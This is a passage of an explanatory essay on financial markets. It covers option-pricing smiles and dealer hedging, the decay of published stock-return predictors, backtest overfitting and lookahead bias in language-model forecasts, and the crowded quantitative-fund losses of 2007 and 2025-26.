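| 1987 | 1.6% |
| 1988 | 7.0% |
| 1989 | 7.7% |
| 1990 | 11.2% |
| 1991 | 13.1% |
| 1992 | 15.3% |

In 1986, implied volatility was about 18.5% at the low strike and 17% at the high one. By 1992 the figures were 19% and 12.5%. Traders call this pattern the smile, although for share indices it mostly slopes downwards. Puts with low strikes, which pay out in a crash, had become expensive compared with other options. Rubinstein attributed this to fear of a crash, which he called "crash-o-phobia".

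Another possibility is that the formula was still right and investors were overpaying for protection. Rubinstein pointed out that, in that case, traders could have made large profits between 1988 and 1992 by selling options with low strikes and buying those with high ones. He thought this so unlikely that he did not test it. Fear of another crash may not fully explain the prices either, since investors would have had to expect a crash like 1987's about every four years to justify them. Constantinides, Jackwerth and Perrakis found no evidence that S&P 500 option prices had become more rational by 2006.

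Traders and economists responded with models that start from the smile. Rubinstein's method calculates the probability that option prices at many strikes imply for each final level of the index. It then builds a tree of price movements that produces those probabilities, with volatility that varies with time and the index level. Derman and Kani developed a similar extension of the formula in *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree*. Banks could use such trees to price unusual options consistently with the ordinary ones already on the market. But a tree is built to fit today's prices, so a good fit is no evidence that it will describe tomorrow's, and its hedges can fail if prices jump.

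The Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees US exchange-traded options and also came close to failure in 1987, adopted a different kind of model. MacKenzie and Bamford report that by about 2000 it was using probability distributions in which extreme price movements are common to decide how much money traders had to deposit. The corporation used the model to help prevent such movements, since larger deposits make a chain of bankruptcies less likely.

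### Option dealers today

Dealers still hedge with delta, and their trades can move share prices. A dealer who has sold options to investors must sell shares as prices fall and buy as they rise, as the portfolio insurers did. A dealer who has bought options does the reverse, which steadies prices. The Risk.net article *Gamma zero* notes that traders who follow price trends within the day watch dealers' positions closely because dealers' hedging affects prices late in the session.

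Options that expire on the day they trade have made the question more pressing. *Much Ado About 0DTEs* (Xu, 2023), written for the exchange that lists these options, reports that they grew from 5% of trading in S&P 500 index options in 2016 to about 50% in August 2023. Their deltas can change much faster than those of longer-dated options. If the index typically moves 1% a day, a 1% fall reduces the delta of a same-day call with its strike at the index from 0.50 to 0.16, but reduces the delta of a similar one-year call by only about 0.025. A dealer hedging same-day calls on $100 million of the index would have to trade about $34 million of shares or futures, compared with $2.5 million for the one-year calls.

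The evidence so far suggests that this hedging calms the market on average. Quantpedia's *Do S&P500 0DTEs Options Increase Market Volatility?* (2026) describes a study that found that the S&P 500 was less volatile on days with same-day options and attributed this to the positions dealers hold. If investors instead bought far more options from dealers than they sold to them, the same hedging would amplify price movements. An average over ordinary days could easily miss this danger, as it would have missed the danger of portfolio insurance, which required heavy selling only after prices had fallen a long way.

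## Published stock-return predictors and the loss of their profits

The option-pricing formula became more accurate for a time because traders used it, but a method of predicting share returns usually becomes less accurate after publication. This is because readers buy the shares with high predicted returns, which raises their prices and reduces the return for later buyers. Since the 1970s, finance journals have published more than 200 such methods for US shares, so researchers can compare returns before and after publication. Some of the original results were partly luck, which complicates the comparison.

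### How researchers build a predictor

A predictor is a characteristic of a company or its shares that has preceded high or low returns. One of the best known is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen more than others to keep doing so. To test a predictor, a researcher ranks all shares by it each month, buys the top fifth and sells the bottom fifth short, with the same amount of money on each side. If the top fifth rises 1.1% and the bottom fifth 0.6%, the portfolio earns 0.5%. Repeating this for every month of the past few decades gives a backtest.

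Researchers judge the result by its t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error. This roughly equals the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. A portfolio that earns 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 3% has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.58 and, over 27 years, a t-statistic of 3.0. The usual threshold is 1.96, because a predictor with no real power has a t-statistic above 1.96 or below -1.96 only one time in 20.

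### After the sample and after publication

McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies. The original studies' data covered 27 years on average, and journals published the studies about four and a half years after the data ended. The new data ran to 2013, an average of 13 years after publication.

| Period | Average return per month |
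|---|---|
| Original study's data | 0.58% |
| After those data end, before publication | 0.40% |
| After publication | 0.26% |

"Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" by McLean and Pontiff compares each predictor's returns with its returns in the original data. On average, returns were 26% lower after the original data ended and 58% lower after publication. A lucky result stops when the original data end, but readers can trade on a predictor only once they know of it. The 26% fall is therefore an estimate of the effect of luck, and the further 32 percentage points are an estimate of the effect of readers' trading.

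The 26% drop probably overstates the effect of luck, since some traders see a paper before a journal publishes it. On average, the papers appeared in an online archive a year before publication. Returns in the first 12 months after the original data ended were also virtually the same as before, whereas a lucky result should have faded immediately. McLean and Pontiff warn that estimates for single years are imprecise.

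Falling returns alone would not prove that readers caused the fall. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) lists chance and changes in risk, trading costs or the sample of companies as other possible causes. McLean and Pontiff accounted for general trends, such as cheaper trading, by comparing each predictor with the average of all predictors in the same month, and returns still fell 53% after publication.

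They also found signs that investors were trading on the published research. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares that a predictor selected, and short sellers bet more heavily against those it ranked lowest. Returns stayed higher where the shares were costly to trade or risky to hold, which would discourage investors from using the predictor. A published predictor's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors, as one would expect if the same investors were using them all. That overlap would expose each investor to the others' forced sales.

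### The best of 1,000 worthless rules

Luck can mislead a single trader with a computer far more than it misleads the average journal author. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculate how much in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*. If a trading rule is worthless, its true Sharpe ratio is zero, but its measured annual Sharpe ratio over y years of data will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, which is 0.45 for five years.

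Now suppose the trader tests n independent worthless rules and keeps the best. The best result will be this many standard deviations above zero on average:

0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/n) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.368/n).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For 1,000 rules the formula gives about 3.24, so the best rule will have a Sharpe ratio of about 3.24 × 1/√5, or 1.45. Its expected future profit is zero before trading costs and negative after them. The table gives the average Sharpe ratio of the best worthless rule for other cases.

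| Rules tested | 5 years of data | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

This is the winner's curse again, except that the trader picks out the luckiest result, with no customers or rivals involved.

Bailey and colleagues calculate that 45 tries on five years of data are enough to produce a Sharpe ratio of 1 by chance. One popular rule is to hold a share whenever its average price over the last m days exceeds its average over the last n days. Trying 40 values of m and 25 of n gives 1,000 versions of this rule. Many of them would make nearly the same trades, so the best would usually score below 1.45, the figure expected from 1,000 independent tries.

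### Stricter tests

One remedy is a higher threshold. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argue that a new factor needs a t-statistic above 3.0 because hundreds of factors have already been tested. Of 1,000 worthless predictors, about 50 would pass the usual threshold and about three would pass this one. But a higher threshold doesn't solve the problem when someone tests many rules privately and reports only the best. On average, the best of 1,000 worthless rules has a t-statistic of 3.24, so it would often pass.

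Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, take account of the search itself. They first calculate SR₀, the Sharpe ratio that the best of n worthless rules would reach on average, and then ask how far the strategy exceeds it:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²)].

SR is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period and T is the number of periods. The skewness s and kurtosis k account for lopsided and extreme returns. A strategy that makes small gains on most days and a huge loss on a few has a negative s, which lowers its score. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns scores above 99.9% if it was the only one its inventor tried, but about 54% if it was the best of 1,000.

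The threshold can be very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded 545 tries and had 139 days of test data, which put SR₀ at 0.26 a day, or about 4 a year. None of the paper's strategies came near it. The threshold was probably too strict, since the formula assumes independent tries and most of the 545 were not trading strategies. But with so few days of data, even a good strategy would have had trouble passing.

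The weak point is n, the number of rules tried, because only the inventor knows how many failed. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), on language models that search for trading strategies, has the software log every strategy it tests and uses that count as n instead of the author's estimate. This works within one project, but the log doesn't include the strategies other people have tested on the same share prices.

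A trader can also develop a rule on older data and test it once on the rest. Bailey and colleagues object that this method also ignores the number of tries, since someone who keeps testing new rules on the unseen data will eventually find one that passes. Traders also know roughly what happened in the period they treat as unseen. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the next six months of data.

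But six months is a short test, since a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would lose money over that period about a quarter of the time. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data to show with 99.9% confidence that it is not noise.

### The dispute over how many predictors are real

Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, tested 452 predictors and found that 65% had a t-statistic below 1.96. At a threshold of 2.78, which allows for the number of tests, 82% failed. They gave larger companies more weight because the shares of tiny companies are hard to trade in large amounts and accounted for many of the original results.

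Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, replied that many of the 452 had never been significant. By their count, the 452 were variations on 240 characteristics, and the original papers had shown clear evidence for only 118 of these. Chen and Zimmermann reproduced 117 of the 118, and 158 of the 161 clear predictors in their own larger collection, using the original methods and periods as closely as they could. This indicates that the original calculations were largely correct, but it doesn't rule out luck, because a lucky result would also reproduce on the same data.

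*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) started from an earlier finding that 35% of predictors replicated and showed how each change in method affected that percentage.

| Method | Share of predictors that pass |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' count | 35% |
| Longer period, 15 more predictors and different portfolios | 55.6% |
| Leave out 34 predictors that the original papers had not shown to work | 61.3% |
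| Measure alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
| Apply a standard correction for many tests | 75.6% |
| Use a model that estimates all the predictors together | 82.4% |
| Apply that model to 93 countries | 82.4% |

Measuring alpha made the most difference, and it is the right way to judge whether a pattern is an anomaly. For example, shares that rise and fall less than the market have earned more than their low risk would justify, so they have alpha. But buying them and selling riskier shares short may earn no raw return, since the portfolio loses when the market rises. An investor who wants the alpha has to hedge the portfolio's market exposure.

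The joint model sorts 153 predictors into 13 themes and treats evidence for one predictor as evidence for similar ones. When many versions of the same idea work in the same US data, each adds little evidence for the others, so the results from other countries are stronger evidence. Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that may use similar strategies, but anyone can check the public data and code.

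Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, estimated that luck and selective publication explain only about 12% of the average published return. This is evidence against the earlier argument by Harvey and colleagues that most claimed findings in the field were probably false. If the predictors were worthless, their published returns would cluster just above the level journals require, but they vary much more. McLean and Pontiff's predictors lost 26% of their return after the original data ended, whereas a set of mostly lucky predictors would have lost nearly all of it. Both results favour the view that most of the well-documented predictors were real.

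### Returns since 2005

A real predictor can still be useless to an investor. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) measured about 200 published predictors through 2005 and afterward. The table gives the median monthly return before trading costs.

| Shares included | Up to 2005 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 0.48% | 0.19% |
| Largest companies, making up 90% of market value | 0.26% | 0.07% |

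For a fund that trades large-company stocks, the return fell from 0.26% a month to 0.07%, or about 1% a year, which even small trading costs would cancel. Published figures are much higher because they come mainly from the earlier period and include thousands of tiny companies.

The best predictor, based on companies' cash profits, earned 0.66% a month in large companies after 2005. To estimate how much of this was luck, Chen and Welch measured the variance of the predictors' t-statistics. If no predictor worked, luck alone would give a variance of about 1. The actual variance was 1.09, so only about 8% of the variation reflected real differences between predictors. Keeping only that share of the best return leaves 0.06% a month, or 0.13% if the return is scaled towards the average predictor's return instead of zero.

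The average t-statistic was still about 0.45. If the predictors' returns were as weakly correlated as in McLean and Pontiff's data, this average would be about 2.3 standard errors above zero. The predictors probably still earn a return on average, but not enough to cover trading costs.

### Which predictors fade most

In *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021), Falck, Rej and Thesmar looked for signs that a strategy would decay. They rebuilt 72 published strategies and found that the Sharpe ratio fell by 43% on average after publication. Falck and Rej work for a trading firm, Capital Fund Management.

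The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in how much of their Sharpe ratios strategies lost. Each later year added five percentage points to the loss, so a strategy published in 2000 would lose 50 points more than one published in 1990. This fits both explanations, since recent researchers have searched the data more thoroughly and recent readers trade faster.

Signs of overfitting explained another 15%. Strategies lost more if they needed more calculation steps or if their backtest depended heavily on a few shares or on the most extreme 0.1% of observations. Measures of how easily other investors could trade a strategy added almost nothing. This seems to conflict with McLean and Pontiff's finding that returns fell further where trading was easy, although the year of publication may already capture the effect of investors reading the paper. A high t-statistic in the original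 study gave little protection against these losses.

How quickly readers remove a profit also depends on whether they draw the same conclusion from the data. Guecioueur (2023, *Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification*) studied a dozen contests on Quantiacs, a website where people write programs that trade futures. Entrants in each contest had the same data and goal, and could not intervene once the contest began. The best entrants won a share of the profits on investments of up to $1 million.

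The programs behaved very differently. In every contest, the average correlation between two entrants' daily trading volumes was below 0.4. In most contests, the Sharpe ratios of the middle half of entrants spanned at least two points, and in many the median entrant lost money. This spread is weak evidence that the programs differed in ability, because over four months luck alone would spread the middle half of a group of worthless programs over about 2.3 points. The low correlation in trading volumes is better evidence that they used different models.

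Beginners' programs reacted strongly to familiar figures, such as unemployment and exports, but only weakly to the figures that predicted returns. When the website nearly doubled the number of variables by adding economic statistics, experienced entrants gained a lot but beginners gained nothing. A public signal can therefore stay profitable for a while because many people who have the data don't use it well.

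### Why some profit must remain

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that a market can't be perfectly efficient if information costs money. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could recover the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would stop reflecting that information.

Suppose a pattern in prices earns $10 million a year if one fund trades on it, and the total falls by $1 million with each additional fund because their orders move prices. The funds share the total equally, and each spends $2 million a year on research. Three funds would earn about $2.7 million each, which covers the cost. A fourth would reduce this to $1.75 million, so it stays out, and the pattern still earns $8 million a year. If research cost each fund $1 million, five would trade and the pattern would earn $6 million.

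Since 2005, the returns from published predictors have lasted longest in the stocks of small companies, which are expensive to trade. Chen and Welch cite an estimate that the average predictor earned about −0.01% a month after trading costs, so competition among traders has reduced returns to almost exactly the cost of trading. A firm with lower costs than its rivals, or with an unpublished signal, can still make money.

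### The claim that AI shortens the life of signals

The example also suggests that AI could shrink profits by making research cheaper. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, go further and put a number on it. They give the time in which a signal loses half its value as 18 months at current levels of AI use, compared with five to seven years before. Their formula is

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ),

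where θ is the rate at which a signal fades by itself and δ is the extra fading that AI causes. The value of δ rises with the share of investors who use AI and with the similarity of their models. They set θ to 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months without AI. A half-life of 18 months then requires a δ of about 0.027, more than twice θ.

Meng and Chen calculated the 18-month half-life from their model rather than measuring it, and they assumed that 70% of institutions use AI and that the similarity of those institutions' signals is 0.6. They tested the model on simulated portfolios and hedge funds, adjusted to resemble real filings. If the similarity were 0.3 and nothing else changed, the model's half-life would be 27 months. The low correlations on Quantiacs are a reason to doubt the 0.6 figure, although large firms that buy the same data and use the same language models may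 have more similar signals than contest entrants do.

The value of θ is also doubtful. Meng and Chen took it from McLean and Pontiff, who did not measure a half-life. The returns they reported did not fall steadily, and the average was higher in the fifth year after publication than in the third or fourth. In the model, θ describes how quickly a single mispricing disappears, whereas McLean and Pontiff measured how far a whole strategy's profits had fallen. The two can differ because a trader could earn money for decades from mispricings that each last a month.

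The measurements show that profits began to fall before today's AI. Chen and Welch's split is at the end of 2005, and Falck and colleagues found that newer strategies were losing more of their profits in US data that ended in 2014. Neither study isolates the effect of AI. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), however, reports that an AI agent earned significant daily abnormal returns in a market where daily profits from older anomalies had nearly vanished by the early 2000s. If that holds up, AI has found new signals as well as reducing the profits from old ones.

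### Language models that remember the outcome

Another problem with backtesting language models is that a model may have read about the outcome during training. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured this with Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023. They gave it only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when the share rose by as much as 318% after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999.

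Gao and colleagues then had the model predict the next day's return from news headlines. In the years covered by its training data, a one-step improvement in the model's rating, such as from neutral to positive, was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. The effect was about a third stronger when the model's recall of the date was one standard deviation above average. In 2024, after the training data ended, the model almost always output "unknown" for the question about dates, and recall no longer affected the accuracy of its forecasts.

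*DatedGPT* (2026) avoids the problem by training a separate model for each year on text written up to that year. It also compares versions of other models trained with and without later text. For a model called PIT-4B, the version trained on later text, which a trader could not have had at the time, had an advantage of 0.40 percentage points in predicting returns.

This kind of error can look like signal decay. A backtest that includes the training years would show a strong signal that suddenly weakens when the training data end, even if no rival had traded on it. Tests that start after that date avoid the error, but they are short, and each new model needs a new test period. A signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would have an expected t-statistic of only 1.2 after 18 months. If signals did lose half their value in that time, traders usually couldn't tell whether a signal had ever worked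 until after it had weakened.

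## Crowded portfolios: August 2007 and the quantitative fund losses of 2025 and 2026

When a trading signal becomes less profitable, a fund can maintain its returns by borrowing more and taking larger positions. Many funds follow the same signals, so they end up holding large positions in the same shares with borrowed money. In August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative funds lost between 5% and 30% of their value in days, while the rest of the share market hardly moved. Smaller losses of the same kind followed in 2025 and 2026.

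### How one fund's sales become another fund's loss

A fund with capital of 100 and positions worth 800 has a leverage of eight. If the positions fall 3%, the fund loses 24, leaving it with capital of 76 and positions worth 776, about ten times its capital. To return to a leverage of eight, as its lenders or its own risk limits may require, it has to cut its positions to 608 by selling 168, more than a fifth of what it owns.

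The sales rise much faster than the leverage. Here is the same 3% fall for three funds, each with capital of 100:

| Leverage | Loss | Sales needed to restore the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 36 |
| 8 | 24 | 168 |

Suppose the first fund lost its 24 on mortgage bonds but sells shares, because shares are easier to sell. A second fund owns the same shares and no bonds, and it also has capital of 100 and positions of 800. If the sale of 168 lowers the share price by 1%, the second fund loses 8 and must sell 56 to restore its leverage. That sale lowers the price by another third of a percent, so the second fund has to sell again.

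If only one fund holds the shares, these rounds of selling soon die out, and the total fall is about 1.5%. With two such funds, it is about 3%. With three, each 1% fall makes the funds sell 168 in total, which causes another 1% fall, and the selling stops only when their positions have shrunk a lot or somebody else buys. A fund knows its own leverage, but it usually can't see how many others hold the same shares.

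### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included Merton and Scholes, bought bonds that looked slightly cheap and sold short similar bonds that looked slightly expensive. The price differences were tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily, and at the start of 1998 it held more than $100 billion of assets on less than $5 billion of capital. Other firms had worked out or copied many of its trades. MacKenzie argues in *An Engine, Not a Camera* that this imitation created a "superportfolio" of overlapping positions that no single firm controlled. On August 17, 1998, Russia defaulted on government bonds, and investors rushed into the safest assets. The price gaps widened, lenders demanded more collateral, and firms with the same trades sold together, which widened the gaps further. The fund lost $550 million on August 21 alone, and by late September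 a group of banks had to rescue it.

The fund's risk model used past prices to estimate how far its positions might move, as if the fund's own size had no effect on those movements. *Endogenous Risk* (2003), by the economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin, describes what the model left out, the risk that market participants create through their own reactions. They compare it to the swaying of London's Millennium Bridge on its opening day in 2000, when thousands of pedestrians adjusted their steps to a slight wobble and made it worse. The size of this risk can't be estimated from past prices if they come from years when the funds were building up their positions. The fund's deployment error included the effect of everyone selling at once, which its small historical error did not.

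### A simple strategy as a measuring instrument

In the week of August 6, 2007, the losses fell almost entirely on funds that used computer models to hold hundreds of shares long and hundreds short, in equal amounts, so that market-wide moves should not affect them. Press reports at the time said that a Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by August 8, the largest fund at Tykhe Capital was down about 20%, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns were normally distributed, even one such day would be unlikely in the lifetime of the universe, which suggests that the standard deviation was wrong for the conditions.

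Outsiders could not see what the funds held. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general type on 3,724 US shares. Every day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The amount for each share is

−(1/N) × (the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday),

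where N is the number of shares. If the average share rose 1%, the strategy sells short a share that rose 3% and buys the same amount of one that fell 1%. This "contrarian" strategy makes money when prices bounce back and loses when they keep going in the same direction. A hurried sale of a large portfolio pushes the same shares the same way for hours or days, so the strategy's losses can reveal one.

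The table gives its results without leverage and at a leverage of eight, meaning $4 long and $4 short for each dollar of capital.

| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy | Strategy at a leverage of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | +0.6% | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.4% | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 | −3.0% | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | 0.0% | +5.9% | +23.7% |

A fund that kept its positions unchanged through all four days would have lost about 4% of its starting capital. One that halved them on Wednesday night would have lost about 10%, and one that closed them on Thursday night would have lost 27%. Cutting risk was prudent for each fund, since nobody knew the selling would end on Thursday, but the cuts added to that day's losses.

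Friday's rebound is the best evidence that the models had not simply stopped working. If the funds had been wrong about what the shares were worth, there would have been no reason for prices to come most of the way back in a day. The results by company size also support this. Over the three days, the strategy lost about 9% among shares in the fourth-smallest tenth of the market and 3.5% among the largest, and made money among the smallest. Khandani and Lo note that these funds would have been most active in medium-sized companies, because large companies offer too little profit and tiny ones are too hard to trade.

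### More leverage for the same return

The same strategy had shown no strain during the crisis of 1998. It gained 1.0% both on the day Russia defaulted and on the day Long-Term Capital Management lost $550 million. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms traded both bonds and shares in 1998 than in 2007, and that there was less money in such strategies and less leverage.

They could measure part of this. The hedge funds in one database that traded shares long and short had over $160 billion at the start of 2007, and the average fund had grown from $62 million in 1994 to $229 million. Meanwhile the strategy's average return had shrunk. Khandani and Lo calculated the leverage that a fund would have needed to earn as much as it did in 1998, when they assume a leverage of two:

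| Year | Average daily return, before costs | Leverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 2001 | 0.31% | 3.6 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| 2007 | 0.13% | 9.0 |

These calculations cover one artificial strategy and do not show what any fund borrowed, although Khandani and Lo say that leverage of four to ten was common among such funds. If real funds behaved at all like this, competition had made them more dangerous to each other in two ways. More of them held the same shares, and a fund that raised its leverage from two to eight would have had to sell at least sixteen times as much after the same fall in price.

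The funds could end up with similar portfolios without coordinating, because they studied the same historical data and found the same patterns, such as momentum and the higher returns on shares with low prices relative to profits. Many also bought their risk software from the same few companies, and that software could lead them to take the same positions.

### Two unwinds, and buyers who disappeared

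A year later, Khandani and Lo (2008), in a second paper also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used records of about 805 million trades to date the selling. They built five portfolios from well-known signals, three that favoured cheap shares and two that favoured momentum. For each day, they calculated how much of the variation in trading between shares the shares' rankings on these signals explained. This figure rose from late July and passed 10% in early August. In the last three months of their data it often exceeded 5%, a level it had never reached before July 2007. Someone was evidently trading heavily in shares that quantitative models rate very highly or very poorly.

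To find the hour, they ran a faster version of the contrarian strategy, which buys the shares that have fallen most in the past five minutes, sells those that have risen most, and repeats this all day. Like a market-maker, it buys from people in a hurry to sell and sells to people in a hurry to buy, and it normally makes steady profits. They found brief losses on August 1, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer run on August 6, from the opening until about 1 p.m. Both seemed to start among financial shares, and in portfolios that held cheap companies and shorted companies with fast-growing profits.

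Things got much worse on August 8, when the five-minute strategy lost 0.19% per trade. It had earned 0.05% per trade on August 1. Apart from momentum, the five signals explained trading no better than they had earlier in the week, so increased selling by quantitative funds does not easily account for the change. Khandani and Lo think that many market-makers had left. By 2007 hedge funds did much of the market-making, and unlike the official market-makers on the exchanges, they had no duty to keep trading. They also had good reason to stop after losing money on Monday and Tuesday.

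Two more measurements support this. First, the same amount of trading moved prices more starting in late July, and more still from August 10 until the end of the following week. By their formula, a $5,000 trade on July 26 moved a price as much as a $353,000 trade had on July 2. That ratio depends heavily on the formula's use of the logarithm of trade size, but the increase itself appears among companies of all sizes. Second, positions that the daily contrarian strategy opened on August 8 and held for five days earned 8.2% without leverage. Such a large return suggests that few people were willing or able to make those trades.

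### Who sold first

Khandani and Lo measured prices and trading volumes but did not have any fund's positions, and they describe their conclusions as "indirect, tentative, and speculative". The forced sale fits the reversal, the losses among medium-sized companies and the unusual trading in shares that models rank highest or lowest, and I know of no news that would explain all three. The departure of the market-makers is less certain, because heavier selling by funds whose models were unlike the five portfolios would also have made prices trend.

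Who sold first, and why, remains a guess. One possibility is that a firm with mortgage losses raised cash by selling shares, its most liquid assets. The timing fits, since August 7 to 9 is about when firms would have finished valuing their July losses. Another possibility is that several managers separately decided to reduce their leverage and didn't realise how many others held the same shares. In their first paper, Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew the answer. They withdrew this in the second, because even those directly involved may not have known everything that happened.

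Some of those involved drew the right lesson within weeks. Matthew Rothman, then an analyst at Lehman Brothers, wrote that the risk models had understated the danger because they did not allow for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

### From summer 2025 to July 2026

In late 2007 Khandani and Lo expected the next such episode to be milder, at least for a while, because investors now knew how large these strategies were and how much damage a hurried sale could do. Outsiders can also see more than they could then, because banks such as Goldman Sachs, which lend to hedge funds and handle their trades, send clients average returns for different types of fund, and the press reports them.

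The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *美股动量策略“血流成河”* (2026) that computer-driven funds did well over the year to July 2026 but suffered several sudden losses that were hard to explain, including one in the summer of 2025 and one in early January. Rallies in the shares of weak companies, which quantitative funds often sell short, contributed to these losses.

The next loss began on June 22, 2026. Goldman's figures, which 鲍 reports in *动量崩塌、韩股巨震，量化基金面临2025年8月以来最惨回撤！*, show that systematic long-short funds had lost 3.6% by July 8, their largest fall since August 2025. Most of the loss came from shares the funds had sold short, especially in the US. The funds were still up 10.8% for the year.

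People had measured the crowding in advance. An S&P index of momentum had risen for almost three years and was at its highest since records began in 2002, and the winners it favoured were largely makers of AI chips. On July 2 UBS warned that leverage in high-momentum shares had fallen but was still high compared with the previous two years, and that more forced selling was possible. Stock-picking funds had done very well from the same trades. *Hedge funds reap June gains by piling into short bets* (Nell Mackenzie, Reuters, 2026) reports that they gained 18.4% in the second quarter, their best quarter in Goldman's records, and that Goldman credited this partly to their joining trades that already had momentum.

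UBS was right about the danger, but its warning was little use for timing trades. Quantitative funds recovered strongly in the rest of July (Knab, 2026, *Momentum breaks quant rebounds*), while the average hedge fund lost 0.8%. Hedge funds as a whole had their worst month against the S&P 500 in more than 20 years, and Stenlund (2026) explains in *Sämsta månaden på 20 år för hedgefonder* that many were cutting their holdings of chipmakers and the largest technology companies. Goldman called it "one of the sharpest hedge fund de-grossing episodes of the past decade" (International Business Times, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Says Hedge Funds Had Their Worst Underperformed Against The S&P*). De-grossing means reducing long and short positions together. Systematic funds then had near-record returns in September. A fund that had halved its positions when UBS gave its warning would have missed half of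 the July and September gains, in exchange for a smaller loss in October.

### October 2026

October's losses were broader. The research firm PivotalPath's index of market-neutral funds fell 2.48%, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 fell only 0.87%, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October*. Among all months of the past ten years, this one was in the weakest tenth, or about the worst twelve, which is less extreme than "worst October on record" suggests. It is still a poor result for funds meant to avoid losing money when the market falls.

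Results varied widely between funds. The table uses figures from Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) and, for the last two rows, Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026).

| Fund or group | October 2026 | January to October |
|---|---|---|
| Quantedge | +7.2% | +60% |
| Citadel (Wellington) | +1.7% | +15.3% |
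| D. E. Shaw (Composite) | +0.7% | +16% |
| Millennium | −2.3% | +5.7% |
| ExodusPoint | −2.4% | +1.6% |
| Balyasny | −3.4% | −2.7% |
| Chinese quantitative funds tracking the CSI 300 | −11% | −8.5% |
| Chinese quantitative funds tracking the CSI 1000 | −16.7% | −13% |

Most of the Chinese losses came from the market's fall rather than from a failure of models. These funds hold shares without selling any short and try to beat an index, and China's main index had its worst month in more than a decade. All six types of fund did worse than their index, but by at most 4.4 percentage points, so at least 12 of the 16.7 points in the last row came from the index. The loss of 3% to 5% at Chinese funds that hedged against the market is a better measure of what went wrong with the models. Even after October, funds measured against one index of small companies were 18.5 points ahead of it for the year.

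More worryingly, different types of fund now fall together. Between the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025, stock-picking, systematic and multi-strategy funds never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. In 2026 they did so three times, on February 4, July 28 and October 15, according to Goldman figures in HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). Before the October 15 losses, hedge funds had been selling a basket of about 100 AI-related shares for five days in a row. An investor who had spread money over all three types to reduce risk held much the same position in each.

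The recent losses of 3.6% in two weeks and 2.5% in a month are far smaller than those of 2007, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the 2007 figures are for some of the worst-hit funds and the recent ones are averages. Investors seem to have learned only part of the lesson of 2007. They now measure crowding and publish warnings about it, but a crowded trade is often profitable until it ends, so a manager who leaves early falls behind rivals who stay.

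### Selling by rule

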